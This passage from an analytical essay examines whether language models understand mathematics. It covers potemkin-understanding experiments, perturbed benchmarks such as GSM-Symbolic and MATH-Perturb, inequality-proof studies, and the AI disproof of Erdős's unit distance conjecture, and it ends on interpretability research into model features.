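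They make this precise as follows. Let X be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An **interpretation** of the concept is a function f that gives each string in X the value 1 (valid) or 0 (not valid). Exactly one interpretation, f\*, is correct. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people can have, and F_l the set that language models can have. A **keystone set** is a smallest set S of strings such that, for every f in F_h,

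if f(x) = f\*(x) for all x in S, then f = f\*.

In other words, no person who misunderstands the concept gets the whole keystone set right. A model has **potemkin understanding** if it gets a whole keystone set right but its interpretation is not f\*. Each string such a model gets wrong is a **potemkin**, named after the Potemkin villages, façades with nothing behind them.

Suppose, for example, that people can have only three ideas about which lengths make a triangle. Some know the correct rule, some check only that the last length is less than the sum of the first two, and some think any three lengths will do. The lengths 7, 2 and 4, in that order, are then a keystone set on their own, because only people who know the correct rule reject them. A model that followed the quiangle inequality, the variant based on Kripke's quus, would also reject them and so pass this one-question exam, but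 it would deny that 60, 70 and 80 make a triangle. Those three lengths would therefore be a potemkin.

It follows that exams designed for people are valid for models if F_l = F_h, though it is enough that every interpretation a model can have is one that a person can have. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people can't, a perfect score doesn't guarantee that they understand it. A model that gets 95% on one sample of exam questions should get about 95% on another sample of the same kind, but we can't infer from this how well it will do the other things that people who pass the exam can do.

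This definition doesn't allow for occasional mistakes. An interpretation classifies each string in one fixed way, so a single wrong answer shows that f isn't f\*. By that standard, a pianist who plays one wrong note doesn't know the piece. To learn anything about understanding in the ordinary sense, we need to know how often models and people fail after passing a keystone.

Whether this failure counts as a potemkin also depends on which questions we use as the keystone. GPT-4o's wrong answer about the triangle is a potemkin only if nobody could state the theorem correctly and still misunderstand it. The question about 7, 2 and a blank would be a much better exam question than asking for the theorem, and GPT-4o would have failed that exam, as a confused pupil would.

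### Definitions first, then uses

In their first experiment, Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones. They chose 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, such as the haiku and the slant rhyme; 9 ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy. None of these is a theorem. GPT-4o's failure with the triangle inequality is an illustration from outside the experiment, and we don't know how often it would have got such questions wrong.

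Seven models defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested each model on three uses of the concepts it had defined correctly. In classification, the model had to say whether an example was an instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance that met certain constraints, such as being about friendship, using dialogue and including the word "gravity". In editing, it had to change an example so that it became an instance or stopped being one.

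In one such failure, GPT-4o correctly explained the 5-7-5 syllable pattern of a haiku, then broke it when completing one. The first line was a blank followed by the word "man", so the blank needed four syllables, but GPT-4o suggested "Old", which has only one.

The overall failure rates, which the paper calls potemkin rates, are 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (The conference text of *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* has 0.44 for classification, but this looks like a misprint, since the rates it lists for the seven models average 0.55.)

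Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing, which gets half of them wrong, corresponds to a rate of 1. A classification rate of 0.55 therefore means that about 28% of the answers were wrong.

A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, fairly criticizes the doubling for making the results harder to interpret. But it then halves all three rates, to 28%, 20% and 20%, although only classification was on the doubled scale, according to the paper. The detailed results confirm this. In game theory, for instance, two models have a generation rate of 1.00 with a standard error of zero, which makes sense if every answer was wrong. If the rate were doubled, half of the answers would have been right, and the standard error couldn't be zero.

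The table includes two further measures from the same paper, which I'll come to below.

| Measure | Published rate | Doubled? | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | Yes | About 28% wrong |
| Generation | 0.40 | No | 40% wrong |
| Editing | 0.40 | No | 40% wrong |
| Incoherence | 0.22 | Yes | 11% inconsistent |
| Automated procedure | 0.62 | Yes | 31% of verdicts unexpected |

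So the models did worse on generation and editing than on classification, although the published rates suggest the opposite.

### How would people have done?

Error rates of 28% to 40% after a correct definition are high. But Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same questions to people, so we don't know how often a person who had defined the concept correctly would have made errors. They reply that people who understood the concepts would not have made mistakes like the ones in their appendix. They selected those examples to illustrate this point, so we can't use them to estimate how many of the other mistakes were of the same kind.

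The results for the separate domains suggest that many of the failures were not failures to understand the concept. GPT-4o failed 78% of the generation tasks in game theory, but only 25% of those on literary techniques and 18% on psychological biases. Some of the game theory tasks were hard. One required a three-by-three table of payoffs with no number repeated and an exact number of Pareto optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A student could understand that definition and still get the table wrong, especially at the first attempt.

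The classification of psychological biases has a different problem because its correct answers depend on opinion. The models had to classify 40 posts from the Reddit forum "AmIOverreacting", and an answer counted as correct if at least two of three psychologists had given it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet disagreed with the psychologists' majority answer about 31% of the time, yet it made no mistakes when generating examples of the biases or editing posts to add or remove one. Perhaps it understood the biases but read some posts differently from the psychologists. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, got about 41% of these classifications wrong but only 9% of those in game theory, where the right answer isn't a matter of opinion.

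Some of the marking also looks doubtful. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding* displays individual questions and answers from the benchmark. One question describes a couple, John and Alexa, who each decide whether to dress up for a date, and asks for a change that makes the game symmetric, so that the payoffs depend on what the players do and not on who they are. Gemini 2.0 gave both of them 2 if they both dress up, 5 if they both dress down and −10 if they differ. That is a symmetric game, but the answer counts as incorrect. GPT-4o's answer differs only in having 3 in place of 2, and it counts as correct. The displayed answers are shortened, so Gemini may have gone wrong further on, but a marking error seems at least as likely. (DeepSeek-V3's failure is real. It returned the original payoffs.)

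The LessWrong post's more basic objection is that students do memorise definitions without understanding them. Avigad's student, who learns the definition of a group in a few minutes, is an example. If such students exist, a definition isn't a keystone, because a person can get it right and still misunderstand the concept. In that case the models' mistakes are not potemkins as the paper defines them, and it is false that no human would define a concept correctly and then make such mistakes in using it. The measured gap between defining concepts and using them would remain, and the post's author accepts it as some evidence that models generalise badly.

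Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They simulated a stricter keystone that required up to four correct classifications as well as the definition, and counted a concept as understood if the model then answered ten further questions correctly. The share of concepts understood rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with all four classifications, which they call a modest gain.

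However, getting all ten answers right is a demanding standard. Someone with an independent 91% chance of getting each question right has only a 0.91¹⁰, or about 39%, chance of getting all ten right. People can be this unreliable even on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) collected 136 simple tasks, such as counting the mugs in a picture, and had four people attempt each one with pen and paper. The people got 90.8% right, even though the researchers had already removed every task that fewer than three of the four could solve. Mancoridis and colleagues used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it shows that we can conclude little from 0.40 without knowing how people would score.

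### Models that disagree with themselves

A model that misuses a concept may have a slightly mistaken but consistent idea of it, like a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, or it may have no single idea of it. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models for examples and non-examples of each concept, and then asked each model in a separate conversation whether what it had written was an example. A model with a consistent idea, even a wrong one, should classify what it wrote the same way both times.

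The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases on average, but the rate varied widely between models. GPT-4o contradicted itself 32% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly less, while o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, did so less than 2% of the time. On game theory, Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself in 52% of cases, which is slightly worse than chance. So inconsistency was a real problem in the early chat models, one that at least some reasoning models had nearly eliminated.

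The second procedure was automatic and started from questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and university subjects. Whenever a model got one right, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and write a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then marked the answers without being told which ones contained errors. In about 31% of cases, it rejected an answer it had intended to be correct or accepted one with a planted error.

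Mancoridis and colleagues consider this a lower bound on misunderstanding. If the model rejects its own answer, it either misunderstood the question and answered wrongly, or misunderstood a correct answer when marking it. They illustrate this with a question that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote about two people, where one person's father's grandfather and the other person's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model answered that the two people are third cousins, then wrongly rejected this answer. The brothers are the two people's great-grandfathers, so the brothers' parents are great-great-grandparents of both, and people who share great-great-grandparents are third cousins.

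The argument shows that there was a mistake somewhere, provided the question had one clear answer. It doesn't show that the mistake was a misunderstanding, because a slip by the writer or the marker would have the same effect. Finding a planted error is also a proofreading task, and experts often miss errors in their own field. A marker that approved everything would be wrong about half the time, and three of the nine models did little better, with 41% to 43% of their verdicts wrong.

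The LessWrong post notes that, oddly, reasoning models contradicted themselves much less than ordinary ones in the first test but did no better in the second. In the second test, for example, o3-mini gave the wrong verdict 33% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-4o. The questions that Stanford AIMS Lab displays suggest a possible explanation. In the first test, the text a model had to classify often included the correct classification. One passage by o3-mini ends with the statement that it is a non-example of strict dominance, so o3-mini could classify it correctly by relying on that statement. In the second test, the errors were deliberately hidden. If this explanation is right, the very low rates of self-contradiction are partly a result of careful reading and are weaker evidence that the models understand the concepts.

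GPT-4o sometimes misclassified a passage even with the label. For example, it wrote a correct non-example of iterated dominance, said clearly that it was a non-example, and then misclassified the passage.

### The same gap in mathematics

Several other tests, some of them in mathematics, compare how well models can describe a concept with how well they can use it. *CORE* (2025) reports that models that had just failed an exercise could usually describe the concept behind it accurately and in full when asked. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly restated the Rational Root Theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve an equation with whole-number coefficients.

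This shows that the failures were usually not due to a missing definition, but it doesn't show how often a model that can state a theorem will fail to use it, because the check covers only exercises the model failed. A model that can recite nearly every definition will be able to recite the one behind almost any exercise it fails, even if it fails only one in a thousand.

*Atomic Thinking of LLMs* (2025) tested mathematical abilities one at a time. All the models were better at recognising a definition than at filling in its missing properties. On judging whether mathematical statements are true, which is close to spotting a false use of the triangle inequality, the open-source models averaged about 30 out of 100. QwQ-32B, described as one of the more advanced models, scored 39.9, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 80.7. This wide spread shows that language models don't all have the weakness to the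 same degree.

*Comprehension Without Competence* (2025) makes a stronger claim, using comparisons of numbers such as 9.9 and 9.11. People who think of software versions or chapter numbers may take 9.11 to be larger, but 9.9 is larger because it equals 9.90. Two models explained perfectly how to compare decimals digit by digit but could not do it reliably. One of them, Claude Sonnet 4, used 9.9 and 9.11 as its teaching example and got them right. The paper calls this a "split-brain syndrome" and attributes it to the architecture of language models, which supposedly handles explaining and doing along separate pathways.

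In the teaching example, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer when it wrote out the steps, so the explanation and the ability were not completely separate. A simpler possibility is that when a model answers at once, it doesn't use what it can explain. The same could be true of GPT-4o and the triangle, since it had to reply with a single number. We can't tell from wrong answers alone whether there are two pathways, because that depends on how the model works inside.

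The gap also appears outside mathematics and definitions. Riemer et al. (2025), in *Position*, distinguish between predicting what another agent will do and adapting one's own behaviour to it. They found that models good at predicting could be poor at adapting, even with very simple partners. Someone who can say that an opponent always plays rock but doesn't respond with paper has the same problem as someone who can state the triangle inequality but accepts a triangle with sides of 7, 4 and 2.

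### Models of 2026

All seven models in the first experiment are now old, and nobody appears to have rerun it on the models of 2026, though some newer tests are similar.

*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) bears on whether a definition is a good keystone. It gave models definitions of technical terms, some of them subtly falsified, and found 69 false definitions that every model accepted. In one example, a standby element is supposed to take over when there is a failure in a primary element. The false version left out "in a primary element", so that any failure would activate the standby. A reasoning model filled the gap from its own knowledge and accepted the definition. In 78 cases, both of the reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one of the simpler models rejected.

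The model needed to know the right definition to fill the gap, so it would be harsh to say it didn't understand the term. We did the same with GPT-4o's statement of the triangle inequality if we read "two sides" as "any two sides". But the model did fail to check the definition as written, and a mathematician who read proofs this charitably would miss errors in them. In some other cases, the model noticed the problem in its written reasoning and accepted the definition anyway.

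*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) is the closest recent comparison of stating a rule with working from it. Three models had to work out the rules of invented physical worlds, state them, and then rewrite them in a usable form. Each model had five trials. Claude Opus 4.7 stated the rules correctly every time, but in two trials it dropped or distorted one when rewriting them. GPT-5.5 kept the content right in all five trials and lost marks only because some of its sets of rules were bloated or badly connected. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed four trials, but in each of them it had already got the rules wrong when first stating them.

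In two of the eleven trials in which a model stated the rules correctly, it got the next step wrong. The sample is small, and rewriting a rule is not quite the same as applying it to a case. Still, the rules were invented, so the models couldn't have known them by heart, and in most of these trials the model went on to use them correctly.

The best current models make few mistakes on elementary questions in general. Kelly and colleagues used only questions that at least one model in a group from earlier in the year had answered wrong. That group included Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. When they tested 18 mostly newer models, the top five answered between 96% and 98% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.8% for people on the original versions. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers were about visual perception, which has little to do with whether a model can use a theorem it can state.

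The remaining mistakes are concentrated in a few groups of questions. Each group contains four close variants, and Kelly and colleagues estimated how often a model would get all four right on four tries each, which takes sixteen correct answers in a row. If a model had a 97% chance of being right each time, independently of the rest, it would manage this for only 0.97¹⁶, or about 61%, of the groups. The top five models averaged 85.8%, so they handled most groups almost perfectly and repeatedly made mistakes on a few. People also tend to repeat mistakes on questions they find hard, so this pattern isn't unique to models, but it does make the mistakes look more like gaps in particular abilities than random slips.

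## Whether the ability goes beyond memorised text

A model's right answers are evidence that it understands a theorem only if it hasn't just memorised them. This is a serious worry with the triangle inequality. Euclid's proof has been in print since 1482, the proof by squaring appears in many lecture notes, and popular books often illustrate the theorem with someone cutting across a field to save time. A model that gives both proofs and then an explanation for a child may only be reproducing three familiar passages with a few words changed.

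Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026), in *Thinking Machines*, point out that models absorb much of their textbook mathematics in the first stage of training, which teaches them to predict text, not to reason. They ask whether a model that writes a proof keeps track of what it has assumed and what it still has to show, or only imitates the writing of people who do.

Researchers call a test contaminated when a model's training text contains the test's questions or answers. A model that scores well on such a test may have solved the problems or remembered the answers, and nobody can tell which from the score. Researchers can address this by altering known problems so that the remembered answer is wrong, or by writing new problems that no training text could contain.

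### New names and numbers

A well-known early test with altered problems used GSM8K, a popular collection of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers but the same solution steps. Most of the 25 models they tested did worse on the new versions. Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, fell from 87% to 79%, though GPT-4o only fell from 95.0% to 94.9%. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and also hypothesised that models copy reasoning steps from their training text and can't reason logically.

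The drops are weaker evidence of memorisation than they first appeared. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) retested 20 of the models, using statistics that allow for the fact that 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent questions. Only 8 models' results changed significantly. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which accounted for half of those 8 cases. A model that makes mistakes with larger numbers has a problem with arithmetic, which doesn't show that it had memorised the original answers.

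In another part of the 2024 study, which is harder to explain away, Mirzadeh and colleagues added an irrelevant remark to each problem. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185. With such remarks, GPT-4o's score fell to 63%, and the best model, o1-preview, got only 77%.

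Memorised answers can't explain this, because the models could solve the problems without the remark. A memorised habit could, since nearly every number in a school problem matters. Children have the same habit. Told that a ship carries 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain is, many of them add the numbers. (Some of the altered problems are also unclear. One asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably think that the donation matters.)

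### Small changes that require a new method

A model could solve a problem with new numbers by applying a memorised method. To test for this, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, wrote two altered versions of each of 279 difficult problems from American high school competitions, keeping the wording as close to the original as they could. The original method still worked on the first version, though the answer was different, but it no longer worked on the second.

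The triangle inequality allows similar changes. To prove |x − y| ≤ |x| + |y|, we can replace y with −y in the usual proof. The false version |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y| looks just as close to the original, and anyone who repeated the usual steps out of habit would "prove" it.

The reasoning model o1-mini solved 94% of the original problems, 95% of the altered versions that could be solved by the same method, and 78% of the altered versions that needed a new one. GPT-4o solved 67%, 62% and 39%. So o1-mini had not just memorised the answers, but it did worse when the original method no longer worked.

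MetaMath-13B, a much weaker model in the same study, shows what memorised answers look like. It solved 32% of the original problems from the collection's public training set, but only 5% of those from the test set. When the problems changed but the method stayed the same, the gap nearly disappeared, with scores of 7% and 8%.

Some of the wrong answers on the versions that needed a new method came from applying the old one. In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table and we choose three at random. The chance that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12, because 10 of the 120 possible groups are consecutive. The altered problem puts the three in order and requires the first to sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. The second person must now be in the middle, which is true of a third of the orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this right in ten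 of twenty attempts. In about three of the other ten, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

Huang and colleagues estimate from a sample that about 40% of o1-mini's errors had a cause like this. The others were ordinary failures on harder problems, so we can't attribute the whole drop to memory. In the 1940s, the psychologist Abraham Luchins found that people make similar mistakes. After solving several puzzles with one formula, they kept trying it on a puzzle where it didn't work. The models in *MATH-Perturb* date from early 2025 at the latest, and today's models may make such mistakes less often.

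### Proving an inequality twice

Two studies from 2025 are closer to the triangle inequality. Zhao, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Ineq-Comp*, altered inequalities in ways that shouldn't trouble anyone who can prove the originals. They began with 75 problems of introductory olympiad level or easier. For one kind of variant, they copied a problem with new letters and combined the two copies, usually by multiplying them. If we do this to the triangle inequality, we get

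|x + y| · |z + w| ≤ (|x| + |y|)(|z| + |w|).

A person would prove the theorem for x and y, note that the same proof works for z and w, and multiply the two results, which is valid because none of the quantities are negative. Zhao and colleagues made the other kind of variant by replacing the variables with simple expressions, such as their squares.

The models had to write their proofs in Lean. One set of problems used the theorem that (a + b)/2 ≥ √(ab) for positive numbers, and its generalisations. With 3,200 attempts at each problem, a small version of Kimina-Prover proved 80% of the original problems, 64% of those with replaced variables, and only 44% of the doubled ones. Models still did badly when Zhao and colleagues gave them a Lean proof of the original problem to start from.

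This could mean that the models had memorised the originals, but at least part of the trouble was writing Lean, since OpenAI's o3 solved the variants easily in ordinary language. Most of the Lean models relied heavily on one automatic command, which tries to prove an inequality by finding a suitable sum of squares. Doubling the variables presumably makes that search much harder, while a person would split the problem in two. Some models named the right theorem in a comment next to the proof but didn't use it, just as GPT-4o stated the triangle inequality and then accepted an impossible triangle.

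Later systems are much better at proving inequalities in Lean. *IneqAgent* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash with algebra programs and proved 175 of 186 problems from four collections. However, the algebra programs find the sums of squares, so the score doesn't measure how much the model could prove alone.

### Right answers without proofs

For *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad wrote 200 new inequality problems. In each, the model being tested must find the best constant in an inequality or the right sign between two expressions, so a program can check the answer. A set of language models then checked whether the reasoning was sound.

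One of their practice problems, which is not part of the test, is the triangle inequality in disguise. It asks for the largest C such that, for all real numbers a, b and c,

√(a² + (1 − b)²) + √(b² + (1 − c)²) + √(c² + (1 − a)²) ≥ C.

The square roots are the lengths of the vectors (a, 1 − b), (b, 1 − c) and (c, 1 − a). If s = a + b + c, these vectors add up to (s, 3 − s). By the triangle inequality, the left side is at least the length of that sum, and

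s² + (3 − s)² = 2(s − 3/2)² + 9/2 ≥ 9/2.

So the left side is at least √(9/2), or about 2.12. It equals this value when a, b and c are all 1/2, so C = √(9/2).

But we could also guess that the extreme case has a = b = c, try a few values, and find the same number without proving anything. Many models did something like this. The table gives the scores of five of the 29 models on the new problems.

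| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 3 mini | 71.5% | 6.0% |
| o1 | 62.5% | 8.0% |
| o4-mini | 65.0% | 15.5% |
| o3 | 37.0% | 21.0% |

The problems were new, so the models can't have remembered the answers. They usually failed to give a valid proof. The most common fault was a gap in the logic, followed by drawing a general conclusion from a few examples.

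The acceptable size of a gap in reasoning is partly a matter of taste. Even the solution supplied with the practice problem cites a theorem that Sheng and colleagues state only for positive numbers, although 1 − b can be negative. The judges agreed well with human markers overall, though the one that checked calculations was right only 71% of the time.

The gap between correct answers and sound reasoning was already shrinking. About one in eight of o1's correct answers had sound steps, compared with more than half of o3's. The length limit also lowered some models' scores. With a higher limit, o3 reached about 31%.

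Newer models do better still on full proofs. On *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, GPT-5.4 produced complete proofs in about 49% of cases. On the 40 questions that also ask for a final answer, it got 75% of the answers right. These problems are harder than those in the table, and there is still a gap between correct answers and complete proofs, but it is much smaller than o1's.

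### From the olympiad to research

Mathematical contests set new problems every year and require proofs. In spring 2025, Ivo Petrov and colleagues had experts mark models' solutions to that year's US olympiad, and published the results as *Proof or Bluff*. Most of the models got less than 5% of the marks, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about a quarter.

That July, unreleased models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In a parallel contest, five public models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, produced no complete solutions.

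In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl was sceptical about the medals. She noted that models often write many solutions and submit the best, as if several students had pooled their work, and that the olympiad's president could not confirm how much computing or human help the companies had used. These are good reasons not to compare the models with the students, but they don't suggest that the models copied existing proofs.

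Riehl's own experience bears more directly on memory, because she found that models were usually right about standard topics and subtly wrong at the frontier of her field. She studies abstract structures called categories. Every model she asked incorrectly answered as if a certain theory worked for a newer kind of category just as it does for ordinary ones. This is the same type of error as the one about the round table, and the models' training text presumably contained far more about ordinary categories.

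By June 2026, the system described in *Goedel-Architect* (2026) had proved 11 of the 12 problems in the 2025 Putnam competition for university students and 3 of the 6 in the 2026 US olympiad. The proofs are written in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, so there is no dispute about gaps.

The project First Proof tests AI on research problems rather than contest problems. Its organisers collect the problems from mathematicians and pay experts to grade the answers. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports the results of the second round, in 2026. The best system got six or seven of the ten problems basically right, meaning that any flaws were minor and easy to repair. Researchers in Zurich and Aarhus had built it around a ChatGPT model that could consult other models when it was stuck. ChatGPT-5.5 Pro without this help got four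 or five.

The systems were good at finding obscure results and at trying familiar techniques for longer than a person would. In one case, a system carried out a strategy that the people who wrote the problem had thought of but found too tedious. The systems also produced a lot of nonsense, and a wrong answer sometimes cost almost $1,000.

### Simple proofs with nothing to remember

Even with a new problem, a model can use whatever it has read about similar ones. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) tried to remove this advantage in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*. Their problems are about letters that don't stand for anything, and the rules of their main proof language fit into a short prompt. In a very easy problem, a model would have to derive C from "A or B", "if A then C" and "if B then C", and justify every step. A program checks the proof.

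The scores vary far more than those on familiar tests. On one basic proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded 94% of the time, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and GPT-4.1 35%. OpenAI reported that o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME, a well-known American contest, but it scored only 6% on one of the harder proof-writing tasks, where o3 scored 22%. The best current systems do well on several of the basic tasks, but no model solves the hardest ones.

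Arkoudas and Batzoglou also tested whether models could check proofs, and found that a model would often make a logical error in the middle of a proof, then correctly judge the same step invalid when it saw the step alone. Suppose a student writes |x − y| ≤ |x| − |y| halfway through a long argument, but spots the mistake at once when her teacher puts it on the board. We would say that she knew better and had lost concentration. The models' errors also don't show simple ignorance, since the relevant rule was available to them. But if such errors are frequent, we can't rely on a model to use what it knows, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou found them even in the top models.

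### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. His approach was to put the points on a square grid, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains.

In a square grid with spacing 1, a point has four neighbours at distance 1. If the spacing is 1/5, it can have twelve. One of them is five steps to the right, and another is three steps to the right and four up, because 3² + 4² = 5². With a spacing of 1/√65 it can have sixteen, because 65 is both 8² + 1² and 7² + 4², as Diophantus noticed. A spacing of 1/√n gives each point more neighbours when n can be written as a sum of two squares in more ways, as long as the grid is large enough to contain them.

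In this way Erdős showed that the number of unit pairs can grow slightly faster than n. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for every ε > 0, the number of pairs is less than n^(1 + ε) once n is large enough. Most mathematicians believed this for 80 years, and in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved it.

The model's construction starts with a grid in a space of many dimensions and projects it onto the plane, as we do when we draw a cube on paper. A cube shows why more dimensions help. If we draw one with every edge 1 unit long, its 8 corners give at least 12 pairs of points 1 unit apart, while a square grid with spacing 1 needs 9 points for 12 such pairs. A cube in k dimensions has 2ᵏ corners, each joined to k others, so we can give every point as many neighbours as we like by increasing k.

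Cubes alone don't give more pairs of points one unit apart than Erdős's grids do. The model used algebraic integers, which are numbers such as √2 that solve certain polynomial equations and behave in many ways like whole numbers. The numbers a + bi, which helped explain the product of two sums of squares, are a simple example, and we can think of Erdős's grid as made of them. With more complicated algebraic integers, the model could build grids in which far more pairs of points are exactly one unit apart.

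The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that the number of pairs grows at least as fast as n^1.014. The exponent is barely above 1, but with enough points the new arrangement beats Erdős's grid by any factor we choose. The number of points needed is enormous. In a small example of the same idea, 1,345 points have only 5,916 unit pairs, while a square grid of 1,296 points has 7,632.

The model can't have copied this disproof, because no earlier one existed. If anything, its training text would have suggested that the conjecture was true, since most of the experts who wrote about it thought so. A machine like Block's, which replays what people have stored in it, could not have produced the disproof.

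Some of the ideas already existed, though. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach but gave it up because such attempts take a long time and often fail. The tools came from algebraic number theory, and few people who knew them well also worked on unit distances. Even with the largest budget OpenAI tried, the model succeeded only about half the time.

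The result came at the start of what Plus Maths' *AI versus mathematics?* calls a turbulent summer for mathematics, which culminated in OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes problem.

### Old methods in new combinations

If a model proves a new theorem, it can't have recited the whole proof from memory. It could still have assembled the proof from methods it had read about, and this seems to be roughly what happened in the unit distance case. Gowers called the result a milestone, but he was also relieved to learn that the model had disproved the conjecture, rather than proved it as he had first thought. Mathematicians expected a proof to require major new ideas.

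Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, argues that current AI systems can't create new kinds of mathematical object, however long they search, because a search requires someone to specify what kind of thing to look for. Nearly all the headline results that AI systems have found on their own are examples or counterexamples of a kind somebody had already described, so finding them meant searching among known types of object. Évariste Galois, by contrast, changed the question by creating a new kind of object, a group attached to each equation, which he used to explain why some fifth-degree equations have solutions in terms of roots and others don't.

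Gangloff presents this as a prediction that could turn out to be wrong, and admits that every new definition is built from existing pieces. The proposed test for a new concept is whether it is short and makes other results possible, which people can judge only afterwards. It is also risky to infer what an architecture can never do from what it has done so far, especially when the record covers only a few years.

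Poincaré described human mathematical invention in similar terms, as combining known facts and choosing the few useful combinations among countless useless ones. If he was right, both models and mathematicians recombine known facts, but they might differ in their ability to choose. Gangloff reports that Gowers finds models search more widely than any mathematician but are worse at judging which attempts to abandon. The unit distance result fits this, because Tsimerman abandoned the approach for sensible reasons and the model, which could pursue less promising approaches, found that it worked.

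Inventing concepts is far too high a standard for understanding the triangle inequality, since almost no one who understands the theorem has ever invented a mathematical concept. The lighthouse problem and the false version with minus signs only require applying known methods to unfamiliar cases, and the better models have now handled much harder problems of that sort.

A model that writes down Euclid's proof may well still be reciting it, as mathematicians do with proofs they have known since school. An ordinary chatbot also may not have the abilities of an unreleased model with a huge computing budget. After the announcement, though, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 could also disprove the conjecture, given a small hint. But memorised text is no longer a good general explanation of how language models do mathematics, so anyone who thinks it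 explains a particular answer needs evidence about that answer.

### Good proofs, poor explanations

In research mathematics, models are often better at proving results than at explaining them, unlike the models that could define a haiku but not write one. The First Proof graders accepted most of the best system's proofs, but the mathematician Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that many citations were missing and that grading AI-generated solutions is "kind of a painful, thankless task". People also wrote clearer versions of the unit distance proof and extended it.

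Understanding AI set out to explain the construction better than OpenAI had, and found the company's diagram confusing. The diagram shows a 16-by-16 grid with a spacing of 1/√65, which gives 912 pairs of points one unit apart. A spacing of 1/5 would have given 976, because fewer of the points' possible neighbours would have fallen outside the grid. We don't know whether a person or a model chose the diagram, so it may not show how well the model could have explained the construction.

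The training text contains many good explanations of the triangle inequality. There were none of the unit distance construction when the model found it, so a clear explanation of that proof would have been better evidence of an ability to explain than any number of explanations of the triangle inequality that use people walking across fields.

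## Whether the explanation matches what happens inside the model

An explanation can be clear and correct without describing how the model that wrote it gets its answers. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the process that produced the answer. Nobody can judge faithfulness from the text alone, so researchers have to look inside the network. Their findings should matter to anyone who agrees with Block that intelligence depends on how a machine produces its answers.

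Most of this research deals with tasks much simpler than proving a theorem. Addition is the best example, because several groups have studied it closely, sometimes in the same models.

### Finding features and changing them

Mechanistic interpretability is research into which computations inside a neural network produce its answers. Researchers can record every number the network calculates, but the numbers aren't labelled with what they represent. A single unit of the network, called a neuron, often has several unrelated functions, so researchers look for features, which are patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable.

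*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes a feature that researchers found in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active when the model received a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge or text mentioning it in any of several languages. To rule out a feature for bridges in general, the researchers checked that only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it strongly. When they set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing the feature changed what the model wrote, so the feature was evidently more than a by-product.

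To explain a particular answer, researchers also have to trace how features influence one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model with 30 million features in place of its neurons, and traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to an answer.

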